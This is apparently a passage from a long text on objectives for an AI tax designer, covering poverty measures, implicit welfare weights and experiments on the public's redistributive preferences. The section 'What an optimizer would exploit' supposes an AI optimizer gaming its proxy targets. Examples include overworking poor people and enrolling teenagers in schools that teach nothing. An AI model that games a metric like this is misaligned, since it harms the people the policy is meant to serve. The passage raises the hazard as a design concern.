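Governments promise to reduce poverty far more often than they promise to maximize a sum of utilities. An AI tax designer with that goal needs a number to bring down, and economists offer several. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010), in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, look back on the family of measures they introduced in 1984:

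P = (1/n) × the sum, over all poor people, of ((L − y) / L)^α

Here n is the size of the population, L is the poverty line and y is a poor person's income. When α is 0, P is the headcount, the share of people who are poor. When α is 1, P is the poverty gap, which adds up poor people's shortfalls from the line. When α is 2, P is the squared gap, which gives more weight to large shortfalls. As α grows further, only the poorest person matters, much as high inequality aversion leads to maximin.

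Suppose five people have incomes of $2,000, $5,000, $8,000, $9,000 and $30,000, the poverty line is $10,000, and the government has $3,000 to give away.

| Who gets the money | Headcount | Poverty gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 0.32 | 0.188 |
| $1,000 to the person on $9,000, $2,000 to the person on $8,000 | 40% | 0.26 | 0.178 |
| $3,000 to the person on $2,000 | 80% | 0.26 | 0.110 |
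| $1,000 to the person on $9,000, $2,000 to the person on $2,000 | 60% | 0.26 | 0.130 |

A planner who minimizes the headcount pays the two people nearest the line. One who minimizes the squared gap gives everything to the poorest person, and one who minimizes the poverty gap has no preference among the three. *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy* (Bourguignon and Fields, 1990) proves that this pattern holds generally. It also shows that a headcount minimizer would take money from the poorest if the rules allowed it. With a budget of $2,000, for example, the planner could take the other $1,000 needed to lift those two people out of poverty from the person on $2,000, who counts as poor either way.

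The squared gap gives the five people welfare weights in the ratio 8 : 5 : 2 : 1 : 0. The poverty gap gives the four poor people equal weights. Under the headcount, a dollar has value only if it lifts somebody over the poverty line. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes a planner who spends $400 of a $1,000 budget on lifting two people out of poverty and has no reason to spend the other $600, because that money can't lift anyone else out.

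The headcount still has some merit. Fields and Bourguignon (1997), in *Discontinuous Losses from Poverty, Generalized Pα Measures, and Optimal Transfers*, cite Adam Smith's remark that a labourer of his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. A man a penny short of the price suffers the full shame, so they add a fixed loss for being poor at all to a loss that grows with the shortfall. Suppose the fixed loss in the example is δ, on a scale where the squared gap of someone with no income is one. The best policy gives everything to the poorest person if δ is below 0.1, splits the money as in the last row if δ is between 0.1 and 0.24, and pays the two people nearest the line if δ is higher.

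Governments rarely know exactly who is poor. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) describes machine-learning models that set cash transfers from facts officials can check, such as a household's size and assets. The models were trained on surveys from 34 countries, home to 76 percent of the world's extremely poor people. When incomes are uncertain, a planner minimizing the poverty gap is no longer indifferent between poor households. An extra dollar narrows the gap only if the household that receives it is still below the poverty line, so it should go to the kind of household most likely to be below it.

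Policies trained to reduce the poverty gap lowered the headcount at least as cheaply as policies trained to lower the headcount. They would cut extreme poverty in these countries from 13 to 1 percent for $211 billion a year, about a fifth of the cost of paying everyone an income equal to the poverty line. They also raised average log consumption by only 1 percent less than policies trained to maximize it, so a utilitarian with logarithmic utility should find them nearly as good. But the models take households' own consumption as given, so they leave out how households respond to taxes and transfers, which is the main difficulty in tax design.

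### The taxes that minimize poverty

Kanbur, Keen and Tuomala (1991), in *Optimal non-linear income taxation for the alleviation of income poverty*, use a poverty measure as the goal in Mirrlees's model. Like equality-times-productivity, poverty measures count income but not free time, which changes the best taxes on poor people.

Suppose a poor worker keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar she earns. A slightly higher tax rate leads her to earn $100 less, which costs the government $40 in revenue and her $60 in take-home pay. A utilitarian ignores the $60, because the free time she gains is worth about that much to her, but a poverty minimizer counts it. If her welfare weight is 2, the total cost of her lower earnings is $160 ($40 + 2 × $60) rather than $40.

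Adding this cost to the earlier calculation for a small change in one bracket gives

T′ / (1 − T′) = (1 − G) / (a × e) − g

where g is the weight of the people in the bracket itself. Without the last term, this is the earlier formula rearranged. Above the poverty line, G and g are both zero, so the best rate is the same as under maximin.

For the lowest earner, the first term on the right disappears if everybody works, because there is nobody poorer for the tax to help. A utilitarian would then set this person's marginal rate at zero. A poverty minimizer would set a negative rate, which is a wage subsidy like the earned income tax credit in the United States.

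For other poor people, the size of the effect depends on how strongly they respond to taxes. Suppose half the population is poor and the planner minimizes the poverty gap, so each poor person has a weight of 2. At the 25th percentile, a third of the people with higher incomes are poor, so G is two-thirds. If a is 0.3 and the elasticity is 0.25, this planner's best marginal rate is 71 percent, compared with 82 percent for a planner who uses the same weights but also counts free time. With an elasticity of 0.5, the rates fall to 18 and 69 percent.

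In the simulations by Kanbur and colleagues, the effect was small, and the best marginal tax rates on poor people were still 60 to 70 percent. The proof that the lowest earner should get a subsidy therefore only weakly supports large wage subsidies in practice.

A government that can levy only a flat tax has to lower everyone's rate to encourage poor people to earn more. *Optimal taxation and public provision for poverty reduction* (Kanbur, Pirttilä and colleagues, 2015) gives the formula for this case. If the average weight ḡ, counting people in proportion to their incomes, is 0.3 and everyone's elasticity is 0.25, doing so lowers the best rate only from 74 to 71 percent, because poor people earn a small share of total income.

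### When may a planner overrule people?

Minimizing poverty can violate the Pareto principle, because cutting unconditional transfers to pay for a wage subsidy can leave a poor worker with more money but worse off in her own judgment. In *Non-Welfarist Optimal Taxation and Behavioral Public Economics* (2004), Kanbur, Pirttilä and Tuomala call the extra term in the tax formula the "paternalistic" motive for taxation.

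Paternalism can also raise taxes. A planner who thinks people work too hard and wants to protect them from exhaustion would tax their earnings more than they would like. A planner who admires hard work would subsidize earnings, even at the top. Both planners can use the same tax formula, so the formula can't determine how much people ought to work.

Overruling someone's choice is easiest to defend when she would agree on reflection. A person who keeps failing to save, or to stop drinking, may want the government's help. Supporters of work requirements sometimes make a similar argument, that people don't foresee how much experience will raise their later pay. Others say that people who receive benefits owe work in return, but such an obligation is no reason to think the work is good for them. A government can't tell from tax records whether someone is making a mistake, just as it can't use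 them to separate talent from taste.

Poverty reduction doesn't have to be paternalistic. In *The optimal income tax when poverty is a public "bad"*, Wane treats poverty like pollution, as a harm to other people who dislike living alongside it. A subsidy for low earnings can then raise total utility because it benefits others.

Henry de Frahan and Maniquet instead change the definition of poverty. They call a person poor only if every combination of work and income that she finds as good as her own lies below the poverty line. Suppose the line is $10,000 and someone lives on $9,000 from part-time work. She is not poor if she would need $12,000 to be as satisfied working full time, but she is poor if $9,500 would be enough. This definition respects people's choices, but a mother might need the $12,000 only because she would have to pay for childcare. They partly allow for this by letting the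 poverty line rise with hours of work.

### Enough for everyone

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that it matters morally whether each person has enough, and that inequality in itself does not matter. Roger Crisp and others have developed this view, known as sufficientarianism. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, distinguish two claims within it. Nearly all defenders accept the positive thesis, that people who have less than enough take priority. Many also accept the negative thesis, that there is no need to redistribute among people who have enough.

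It is hard to say where to put the threshold, or why a dollar should matter so much more just below it than just above. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, replacing the old international line of $2.15 a day with the new $3.00 line, which uses more recent prices, raises the cost of the transfers by 64 percent.

Some defenders, including Robert Huseby and Dick Timmer, give more priority to people who are further below the threshold. The squared gap does this too, and its weights shrink to zero as people approach the threshold, so a small error in placing it makes little difference to anyone nearby. This is a good answer to the complaint about a sudden jump, but it doesn't help with large disagreements about how much is enough.

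Another option is to give up the negative thesis and apply a different principle, such as utilitarianism, to people above the threshold. Basili and colleagues suggest using sufficiency only as a test of whether a society needs to act. Policymakers could then use other principles to decide what to do.

To set the threshold, Crisp appeals to an impartial spectator and Timmer to democratic procedures. Basili and colleagues show that a majority vote can work without giving anyone a reason to misstate their view, provided that preferences are single-peaked in a suitable way, meaning that voters like options less the further they are from their favourite.

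### What people are able to do and be

Sen thinks that whether people have enough should be judged by their capabilities rather than their income. Capabilities are what people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need more money than other people to get around equally well. Sen also distinguishes capabilities from what people actually do. A person who is fasting eats as little as a person who is starving, but could choose to eat. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities and argues that justice requires a minimum level of each.

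A capability objective can account for free time, which an income-based poverty measure ignores. For example, a work requirement and a wage subsidy may both raise a poor person's earnings, but the requirement takes away an option while the subsidy adds one.

Ranking policies by capabilities requires deciding how much health is worth a given amount of education. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme publishes with researchers at Oxford, gives health, education and living standards a third of the weight each. Each third is split equally among its indicators, and education has two while living standards has six. A child out of school therefore counts as much as a lack of electricity, safe water and adequate housing combined. A poor family might well disagree with that weighting. Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson (2024), in *From Benefit-Cost Analysis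 to Social Welfare*, note that such objective lists make people comparable but don't respect their preferences.

Basili and colleagues measure a person's shortfall by counting the levels that separate them from the threshold in each dimension. The weights are implicit in how finely each dimension is divided. If statisticians split each level of health into two, health would count twice as much.

*Haves and Have-Nots (2023)* analyses a rule under which a person has enough only if they reach the threshold for every good, however much they have of the others. Applying this rule requires no weights, but a government that can't afford to bring everyone up to every threshold still has to choose between a clinic and a school. In a debate with Foster at the Center for Global Development, the economist Martin Ravallion argued for tracking the indicators separately instead of combining them into a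 single index. That is reasonable for a statistical agency, but an AI tax designer has to choose one tax schedule.

### What an optimizer would exploit

Of these objectives, the squared poverty gap is the closest to being usable as it stands, once someone has chosen the poverty line and the measure of income. It falls with every dollar that reaches a poor person, so a learning system gets feedback at each step, whereas the headcount changes only when someone crosses the line.

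But an optimizer would exploit whatever the income figures leave out. If it could impose work requirements, it would make poor people work exhausting hours for a little more pay. Household surveys usually divide consumption equally among family members, so a transfer that a husband kept for himself would count as helping his wife and children too. The optimizer would also accept any loss to people above the poverty line, as long as they stayed above it, if someone below the line gained one more cent. Giving some weight to everyone's utility, including their free time, would limit the overwork and the losses above the line, but it would bring back the problem of choosing weights.

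A strict sufficiency objective also gives the same score to every schedule that leaves everyone with enough, including wasteful ones, so the designer needs a second criterion to choose among them.

The Multidimensional Poverty Index counts a household as poor only if its weighted deprivations add up to at least a third, and ignores the deprivations of all other households. Suppose an optimizer rewarded for lowering the index can connect one of two equally large households to electricity, and lacking electricity has a weight of 1/18. If the first household's deprivations total exactly 6/18, connecting it removes the whole 6/18 from the index, because the household no longer counts as poor. If the second household's total 12/18, connecting it removes only 1/18. The optimizer would therefore connect the first household, which is less deprived, because the reward is six times as large.

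An optimizer cannot yet target capabilities directly, because surveys mostly record what people have done and seldom what they could have done. The designer would have to use achievements such as years of schooling instead, and the optimizer could raise those by keeping teenagers enrolled in schools that teach them nothing.

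## Can the weights be read off the taxes we already have?

The inverse method treats an existing tax schedule as if a planner had chosen it as the best one available, and works out the welfare weights that planner must have had. Economists call these the schedule's implicit weights. François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro pioneered the modern version of the method. An AI tax designer could copy such weights into its objective without anyone first having to settle a question of moral philosophy.

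### Running the formula backwards

The formula for the best marginal rate, T′ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e), starts from G, the average weight of everyone who earns more. Rearranging it gives

T′ / (1 − T′) = (1 − G) / (a × e)

and therefore

G = 1 − a × e × T′ / (1 − T′)

In the top bracket, G is the weight of top earners. The earlier figure of 0.72 for the United States comes from this formula. With a top rate of 42.5 percent, an elasticity of 0.25 and an *a* of 1.5, G is 1 − 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.425 / 0.575.

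The same tax rate can imply very different weights in different countries. *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) puts *a* at 3.158 for Dutch earnings. People above a high threshold there earn about 1.5 times the threshold on average, compared with three times in the United States. With an elasticity of 0.25, a top rate of 60 percent would imply a weight of 0.44 in the United States but −0.18 in the Netherlands. The Dutch weight is negative at any top rate above 56 percent, the rate that maximizes revenue.

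Below the top bracket, G averages the weights of everyone with a higher income, so finding the weight at one income requires comparing G at two nearby incomes. In the town from the earlier example, 412 people earn more than $50,000, and 400 of them earn more than $51,000. If the marginal rate is 40 percent at both incomes, and *a* and the elasticity are also the same, G is 0.75 at both. The 12 people in between therefore also have an average weight of 0.75.

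If the rate at $51,000 is 41 percent instead, G there falls to 0.74. The weights of all 412 people add up to 309 and those of the top 400 to 296, which leaves 13 for the other 12 people, or about 1.1 each. One percentage point of extra tax on the people just above them has raised their implicit weight by more than 40 percent. Real tax rules often make marginal rates jump over a short range of income, so the method can assign very different weights to people who earn almost the same.

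### France, the United States and the Netherlands

Bourguignon and Spadaro studied the French tax system of 1995. According to *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* (Lockwood and Weinzierl, 2014), they found that the system implied negative weights for high earners unless people's work responded only weakly to taxes.

Lockwood and Weinzierl applied the method to the United States for every year from 1979 to 2010, using official income figures for eight groups and federal tax rates. With an elasticity of 0.3, the weights generally fell as income rose, as a utilitarian would expect. But the weights of high earners rose sharply in the late 1980s, after the tax reform of 1986, and remained higher. The size of this increase depends on the assumed elasticity.

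| Assumed elasticity | Weight of the top 1 percent, 1980 | Weight of the top 1 percent, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | about 0.5 |

Americans may have come to care less about redistribution, or they may have cared as much as before but come to believe that taxes do more damage. In the second case, the elasticity they assumed must have more than doubled between 1980 and 2010, although official estimates stayed low throughout. Lockwood and Weinzierl conclude that the existing data can't show which explanation is right. The choice of year matters because the estimated welfare loss from rising inequality over the period is three times as large with the 1980 weights as with the 2010 weights.

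Dutch elections offer a cleaner test because the main parties submit detailed tax plans to CPB, an independent economic bureau, which assesses them all using the same elasticities. Disagreement about how people respond to taxes is therefore less likely to distort the inferred weights. Jacobs and colleagues worked out the weights behind the 2002 plans of the Socialist Party, the Labour Party, the Christian Democrats and the conservative-liberal VVD.

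The left-wing parties gave more weight to the poor and less to the rich than the right-wing parties did, but the differences were small. All four parties' weights were close to those of the existing tax system. *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class* (Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen, 2016), an earlier version of the study, calls the country's heated debates about redistribution "mostly hot air".

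All four parties also gave people on middle incomes a higher weight than the poor. One reason is that Dutch marginal rates rise with income up to about the middle of the distribution, which raises implicit weights as it did in the town. Taken literally, these weights mean that even the Socialist Party would want to take a euro from a poor worker and give it to someone in the middle if nobody's earnings responded. The result held under every elasticity Jacobs and colleagues tried. Top earners had a weight of about zero. It was slightly negative in the main calculation, but a lower elasticity would make it positive.

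Jacobs and colleagues suspect that politics explains these patterns better than ethics does. Parties compete for middle-income voters, need coalition partners after the election, and face groups that will fight to keep what they have. The researchers therefore prefer the term "political weights".

### Hendren's test of efficiency

Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, found a use for implicit weights that doesn't require anyone to agree with them. He starts from what it costs the government to make people at a given income one dollar better off through the tax system. If nobody changed their behaviour, the cost would always be a dollar. But a tax cut for high earners leads them to earn more, and the extra tax they pay offsets part of the cost. With a larger earned income tax credit, the cost is more than a dollar, because people enter work or adjust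 their earnings to claim more of the credit.

Hendren used all US income tax returns for 2012 and elasticities from earlier research to estimate that a $1 gain costs about $0.65 to provide to people at the top of the income distribution and $1.15 to people at the bottom. Taking $1 from the poor would therefore pay for a gain of about $1.77 for the rich. With other plausible assumptions, the figure is between $1.50 and $2.

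These costs are also the implicit weights. A government that left taxes unchanged would have to think that a dollar for a poor person was worth 1.77 times as much as a dollar for a rich one. It would redistribute more if it thought the ratio was higher and less if it thought it was lower.

The weights can test whether a project is efficient. Suppose a project gives the rich $1.25 and costs the poor $1. The government could instead take the same $1 from the poor through taxes and give the rich $1.77, so even someone who cared only about the rich should reject the project, although its gains exceed its costs in dollars.

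Another project gives the poor $1 and costs the rich $1.50, a net loss of 50 cents. Suppose the government also cuts taxes on the rich by enough to make up their $1.50. At 65 cents per dollar, the tax cut costs the government about 98 cents, which it can recover by making the poor 85 cents worse off. The rich end up where they started and the poor are 15 cents better off. An egalitarian and a libertarian could both support the package, whatever they think of current taxes.

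Hendren's method revives Kaldor and Hicks's idea that winners could compensate losers, but includes the cost of the compensation. The argument still depends on the government actually changing the taxes. If it carries out the second project alone, the rich lose $1.50, and whether that is acceptable is again an ethical question. The test also works best for small projects whose winners and losers have different incomes. If a new road helps one person who earns $50,000 and harms another who earns the same, an income tax can't move money from the first to the second.

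### Who gains most and who counts most

A government might give a family priority because it expects the family to benefit more than others would, or because it cares more about that family. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, separate these two reasons in transfer programmes. They studied PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families about $20 a month if their children attended school and the family visited a doctor regularly.

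Officials had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to join in 1998, while the rest waited until 2000. Björkegren and colleagues compared the two groups using a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how a programme's effect varies with people's characteristics. From this they predicted the gains in consumption, child health and school attendance for each of 6,642 households.

They then looked for the weights that best explained the programme's ranking of these households. If the programme put one household above another that would gain twice as much, the first must have had more than twice the weight, unless the ranking was a mistake. They call the results welfare weights, but the weights multiply a gain in the logarithm of consumption rather than in dollars, so they are utility weights.

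| Characteristic | Difference in priority | Difference in implied weight |
|---|---|---|
| Head of household is indigenous | +47% | −12% |
| One more person in the household | +14% | +6% |
| Twice the income | −16% | −9% |

The programme's ranking gave Indigenous households priority, but it implied a lower welfare weight for them than for other households. They gained so much more from the programme that equal weights would have given them much higher priority.

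The 12 percent figure is uncertain because it depends on a fixed value that the calculation assigns to enrolling any household, whatever the measured effects. Björkegren and colleagues estimate this value at 0.47 with a standard error of 3.75, so the data barely restrict it. Suppose enrollment would raise log consumption by 0.20 in an indigenous household and by 0.10 in another. With equal weights and no fixed value, enrolling the first household is worth twice as much as enrolling the second, but with a fixed value of 0.47 it is worth only 18 percent more. The reported margin of error accounts for the uncertainty in the fixed value and still excludes equal weights.

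Officials probably never meant to count indigenous families for less, so it is unclear whose judgement the lower weight represents. They designed the ranking to identify poor households and did not use estimates of who would gain most. Björkegren and colleagues therefore present the method as an audit that officials can use to find weights they dislike and change the ranking.

The choice of what to include in the model can also mislead an auditor. If officials favour a group that the model leaves out, the results may show this as a preference based on income or family size. The method also assumes that officials place no value on any outcome the researchers leave out. And it needs an experiment that includes both people who qualify for the programme and people who don't. Such experiments are much rarer for income taxes than for transfers.

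### Should an AI tax designer copy the weights?

Implicit weights are inferred from taxes set by politicians who had to win elections and balance budgets. In the Netherlands, 92 percent of the measures in the 2012 coalition agreement had already appeared in election programmes, so voters had a chance to object. Copying these weights would also stop economists and programmers from quietly substituting their own.

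But the method treats everything that shaped the tax system as an ethical judgement. If lobbyists win a lower top rate, top earners' implicit weight rises just as it would if voters had become more sympathetic to them. Lockwood and Weinzierl add that voters may choose politicians for reasons unrelated to tax, and that legislators may want a simple system, a goal the standard model ignores. The Dutch results suggest that inertia matters a great deal, because socialists and conservative-liberals surely disagree about fairness more than their nearly identical weights imply.

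Negative weights would be dangerous because, like the logarithmic objective described earlier, they would reward a designer for destroying top earners' money. A programmer could replace negative weights with zero, but the programmer would then be making an ethical decision to depart from the existing system.

Even without such problems, a designer can't use the weights to decide how much to redistribute. Putting the weight of 0.72 back into the formula, with the same elasticity of 0.25, returns the US top rate of 42.5 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the implied weight is 0.45, and the best rate is again 42.5 percent. *Efficient Welfare Weights* (Hendren 2019) points out that a change in how progressive taxes are always scores zero under these weights. This is also why Heathcote and Tsujiyama found almost nothing to gain from reform once they matched their objective to the US tax system.

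Implicit weights can still lead to a new recommendation when circumstances change. Suppose the government closes loopholes and the elasticity falls from 0.25 to 0.15. A designer that keeps the old weight of 0.72 would raise the top rate to 55 percent. If the elasticity had instead fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, the old weight would be 0.45 and the new rate 48 percent. The designer can't tell which weight legislators had in mind without knowing what elasticity they believed in when they set the old rate, and Lockwood and Weinzierl could not find that out for the United States.

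## What weights do members of the public choose?

The weights behind an existing tax system reflect lobbying, inertia and guesses about how people respond to taxes, as well as ethics. An experiment can try to isolate the ethics. Capozza and Srinivasan (2024), in *Who Should Get Money?*, had nearly 4,000 Americans decide on transfers between strangers and worked out welfare weights from their choices.

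In the basic version, each participant saw the after-tax incomes of two real people. One had $70,000 a year, and the other had between $8,000 and $500,000. Both people started with a $1,500 bonus, and the participant chose between two options for redistributing the money. The first moved $500 from the richer person to the poorer. The second moved more, but the amount received could differ from the amount taken.

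Suppose a participant is indifferent between moving the $500 and taking $1,125 from the richer person to give the poorer one $875. The second option takes $625 more from the richer person and gives the poorer one $375 more, so this participant values a dollar for the richer person at 375/625, or 60 percent, of a dollar for the poorer one. Four choices for each pair of people were enough to find roughly where a participant became indifferent. The researchers promised to carry out one choice by one randomly selected participant.

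The choices didn't mention taxes or government, so somebody who opposes high taxes because they discourage work, or because politicians waste the money, could still favour the poorer person.

### How progressive are the answers?

Capozza and Srinivasan summarize the weights by applying the isoelastic formula to after-tax income, and find an average inequality aversion (γ) of 0.34. They write that someone with twice another person's income gets 66% of that person's weight, but a γ of 0.34 gives 79%. The 66% figure matches a γ of 0.6, the top of the range from 0.3 to 0.6 that they recommend to tax designers.

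| Source of the weights | γ | Value of a dollar for someone on $20,000, in dollars for someone on $100,000 | Average marginal tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US income tax schedule | 0.10 | 1.17 | 28% (actual) |
| US transfer programmes | 0.27 | 1.54 | – |
| Public, low estimate | 0.3 | 1.62 | 41% (best) |
| Public, high estimate | 0.6 | 2.63 | 53% (best) |
| Weights inversely proportional to income | 1 | 5.00 | 62% (best) |

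The public's weights, measured by γ, are three to six times as progressive as those implied by the tax schedule, but much less progressive than the inverse-income weights that economists often assume. The leaky transfer from the first section, in which 60 cents of each dollar arrived, is worthwhile if a dollar to the poorer person counts for more than $1.67 to the richer person. That threshold falls inside the public's range, so the experiment doesn't show whether Americans would approve the transfer.

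The best rates in the table, which assume an elasticity of 0.25, are 13 to 25 percentage points above the current average. They are higher than current rates at nearly every income except between about $150,000 and $200,000. The public's weights give top rates of 62 to 70 percent when applied to the top incomes in Diamond and Saez's example. The actual top rate was 42.5 percent when Diamond and Saez wrote.

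Turnout doesn't seem to explain why the tax schedule's weights are less progressive than the public's, because the median γ is still 0.45 when people who are likely to be registered voters are given more influence. Capozza and Srinivasan also calculate how much extra influence different income groups would need to bring the public's weights closer to the schedule's. Most of the extra influence goes to the richest tenth, and it closes 44 to 58 percent of the gap. This is only weak evidence that politicians listen mainly to the rich, since the pattern of influence was chosen to close the gap. Legislators may instead have believed that people respond more strongly to taxes than the researchers assume.

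### Eight versions of one experiment

Capozza and Srinivasan ran the experiment in eight versions, with about 500 people in each.

| Version | γ | Value of the poorer person's dollar, as in the previous table | Leaky transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First wave, real money* | | | |
| Everyone compared with a person on $70,000 | 0.37 | 1.81 | Approve |
| Same, but described as giving money to both people | 0.51 | 2.27 | Approve |
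| Everyone compared with a person on $500,000 | 0.10 | 1.17 | Reject |
| Same, but described as giving money to both people | 0.14 | 1.25 | Reject |
| *Second wave* | | | |
| Real money, exact incomes | 0.53 | 2.35 | Approve |
| Hypothetical money, exact incomes | 0.76 | 3.40 | Approve |
| Real money, income brackets | 0.07 | 1.12 | Reject |
| Real money, income brackets, participant may be one of the two people | 0.46 | 2.10 | Approve |

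People redistributed more when the wording didn't involve taking money from anyone, and also when the money was imaginary. Comparing everyone with a person on $500,000 lowered γ, partly because it lowered the highest possible γ. A participant who always chose to take the most from the richer person would have a γ of only 0.57 in that version, compared with 2.25 in the basic version.

The effect of income brackets is harder to explain. In both the "exact incomes" and the "income brackets" versions with real money, participants were impartial and had nothing to gain. Yet γ fell from 0.53 to 0.07 when they saw, for example, "$375,000 and above" instead of $500,000. Capozza and Srinivasan point out that the estimate depends on how much participants thought people in the top bracket earned, but their beliefs seem unlikely to explain such a large drop.

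The range of 0.3 to 0.6 comes from the medians of only three versions: the first two in the table and the one with real money and exact incomes. Excluding each of the others is reasonable, but together the exclusions remove the three lowest averages and the highest. A different statistical method applied to the same three versions gives a range of 0.19 to 0.27, and the leaky transfer fails at every value in that range.

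In a plan also titled *Who Should Get Money?*, Capozza and Srinivasan (2025) propose a follow-up that could settle some of these doubts. It would ask 2,000 Americans the same questions twice, four weeks apart, to see whether their weights are stable. To test whether the first offer influences later answers, half would start with a transfer that takes $700 and delivers $300, and half with one that takes $300 and delivers $700. Some would also have to choose between the final incomes their decisions produce, and couldn't continue until the two answers agreed. The main analysis would use the method that gave the lower range in 2024. The registry entry, *Social Marginal Welfare Weights 2* (Capozza and Srinivasan, 2025), lists no results.

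### Asking about well-being instead of money

For *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 British adults how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point on a ten-point scale. Participants gave each one-point step a score between 0 and 100, with the step from 2 to 3 fixed at 100. The median score for the step from 9 to 10 was 49, and the answers overall imply an inequality aversion of 0.48.

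The 0.48 figure measures aversion to inequality in well-being, so it isn't directly comparable to the American figures, though the numbers are similar. It gives utility weights, which a tax designer still has to multiply by the marginal utility of money. Suppose life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, and someone on £20,000 scores 7 while someone on £100,000 scores 8. An extra pound then raises the poorer person's satisfaction five times as much, and each unit of that gain counts for about 7 percent more. Overall, an extra pound for the poorer person counts about 5.3 times as much as one for the richer person, at least twice the ratio that Americans chose when they dealt with money directly.

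The British may be more egalitarian than Americans, or people who move money between strangers may not believe that an extra dollar does five times as much good for someone with a fifth of the income. If the second explanation is right, a designer who used the British answers would be overruling that belief by assuming that utility is logarithmic in income, which Hammitt argued no choice can confirm.

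In the British survey, 21% of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all. This group's inequality aversion was −0.10, compared with 0.61 among people who said the questions made complete sense. Confused respondents tended to give every step the same score, so the survey's overall estimate of inequality aversion may be too low.

The form of the question also affects the answers in earlier research on income. According to Layard and Oparina, studies that ask about taking money from one person to give to another usually find a γ between 0.1 and 0.5. Studies that ask people to choose between whole societies, one richer and one more equal, find values from 1 to over 3. An AI designer using a γ of 0.1 would leave US taxes roughly as they are, while one using a γ of over 3 would come close to maximin.

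### Who deserves a tax break?

Surveys that describe people more fully find that respondents care about more than income. Saez and Stantcheva's *Online Appendix for "Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory"* reports a 2012 survey that asked roughly 1,100 Americans which of two people or families was more deserving of a $1,000 tax break.

| First | Second | First deserves it more | Equally deserving | Second deserves it more |
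|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves spending money | Frugal, with the same income and tax | 4% | 74% | 22% |
| Works 60 hours a week at $10 an hour | Works 20 hours a week at $30 an hour | 43% | 54% | 3% |
| Earns $50,000, pays $15,000 in tax | Earns $40,000, pays $5,000 in tax | 55% | 37% | 8% |
| Earns $50,000, pays $10,000 in tax | Earns $40,000, pays $10,000 in tax | 4% | 40% | 56% |

Hardly anyone gave the tax break to the person who loves spending, though a utilitarian should if a dollar adds more to that person's well-being. The second row fits Fleurbaey and Maniquet's concern for people who work long hours at low wages, but a small majority thought hours made no difference.

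In the third row, both families have $35,000 left after tax, so a strict utilitarian would call them equally deserving, but most people favoured the family that paid more tax. In the fourth row, both pay the same tax, so a strict libertarian would call them equally deserving, but most people favoured the family with less money. The 37 and 40 percent who answered "equally deserving" weren't necessarily strict utilitarians or libertarians. When the first family in the third row paid $16,000 and kept only $34,000, a utilitarian and a libertarian would both have favoured it, but 28 percent of people still called the families equally deserving.

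Most people therefore seem to mix the two principles. Matthew Weinzierl's 2014 survey found that most people wanted taxes to depend at least partly on equal sacrifice, the idea that paying for government should reduce everyone's well-being by the same amount. Saez and Stantcheva used a larger set of comparisons to calculate the flat tax rate that respondents' weights would imply if taxes didn't change anyone's earnings. The rate was 85 percent for liberals and 57 percent for conservatives. It was 73 percent for all respondents, but fell to 61 percent when the calculation left out families earning $500,000 or more.

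People also care why someone is poor. Respondents ranked four recipients of equal benefits, putting a disabled person who couldn't work first, closely followed by an unemployed person looking for a job. The other two, an unemployed person and a welfare recipient who weren't looking for work, came far behind. Participants in the transfer experiment knew only that a recipient had $8,000 a year, and had to guess the reason. The weight they gave that person is presumably an average over the people they imagined, so it would be too low for a disability benefit and too high for a payment to people who could easily find work.

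In an experiment published in 2020 by Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden, American and Norwegian spectators decided whether to redistribute a bonus that one of two workers had won in a lottery or earned by working better. About 30 percent of the Americans were libertarians, who left the inequality in place whatever its source. Capozza and Srinivasan cite this study, along with Stefanie Stantcheva's 2021 research on how people reason about taxes, as evidence that efficiency has little influence on choices about redistribution. If so, the public's answers may be a better guide to what people find fair than to how much total income they would give up for fairness.

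### Lawyers, health care and bus tickets

Weights for cash may not apply to public services. Caspi, Gilman and Rafkin (2024), in *Preferences for Rights*, had 1,800 Americans allocate goods to low-income people in Memphis, Tennessee. In one experiment, a lottery had given a good to one of two similar people, neither of whom knew the result. Participants could pay to stop the researchers from rerunning the lottery. Someone who cared only about the recipients' well-being would have no reason to pay, yet 53 percent did when the good was a lawyer or health care, and 46 percent when it was a bus ticket or a YMCA membership.

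The 46 percent probably includes people who misunderstood, so the gap of about eight points is more reliable evidence that people treat some goods as rights. Participants were also 64 percent more likely to give something to all ten people in a group, instead of concentrating help on the poorest, when allocating a lawyer or health care than when allocating cash or one of the ordinary goods. Confusion is less likely to explain this result. A designer that used the public's cash weights to allocate health care might therefore target it at the poor more narrowly than the public wants.

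### Is the average anyone's view?

In the transfer experiment, 65 percent of participants gave lower weights to richer people overall, and 35 percent gave them higher ones. Some of the second group may have wanted to undo part of the redistribution that taxes already achieve. Only a quarter of participants chose weights that consistently rose or fell with income, so most did not choose the smooth curve that a designer would use.

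Republicans had a γ about 0.24 lower than other participants, and people with above-median incomes had one about 0.16 lower. If 28 percent of Americans are Republicans, an average γ of 0.34 corresponds to roughly 0.17 for Republicans and 0.41 for everyone else. Republicans would then value the poorer person's dollar at 1.3 times the richer person's and reject the leaky transfer, while other Americans would use a ratio of 1.9 and approve. At the average γ, the ratio is 1.73, just enough to approve the transfer.

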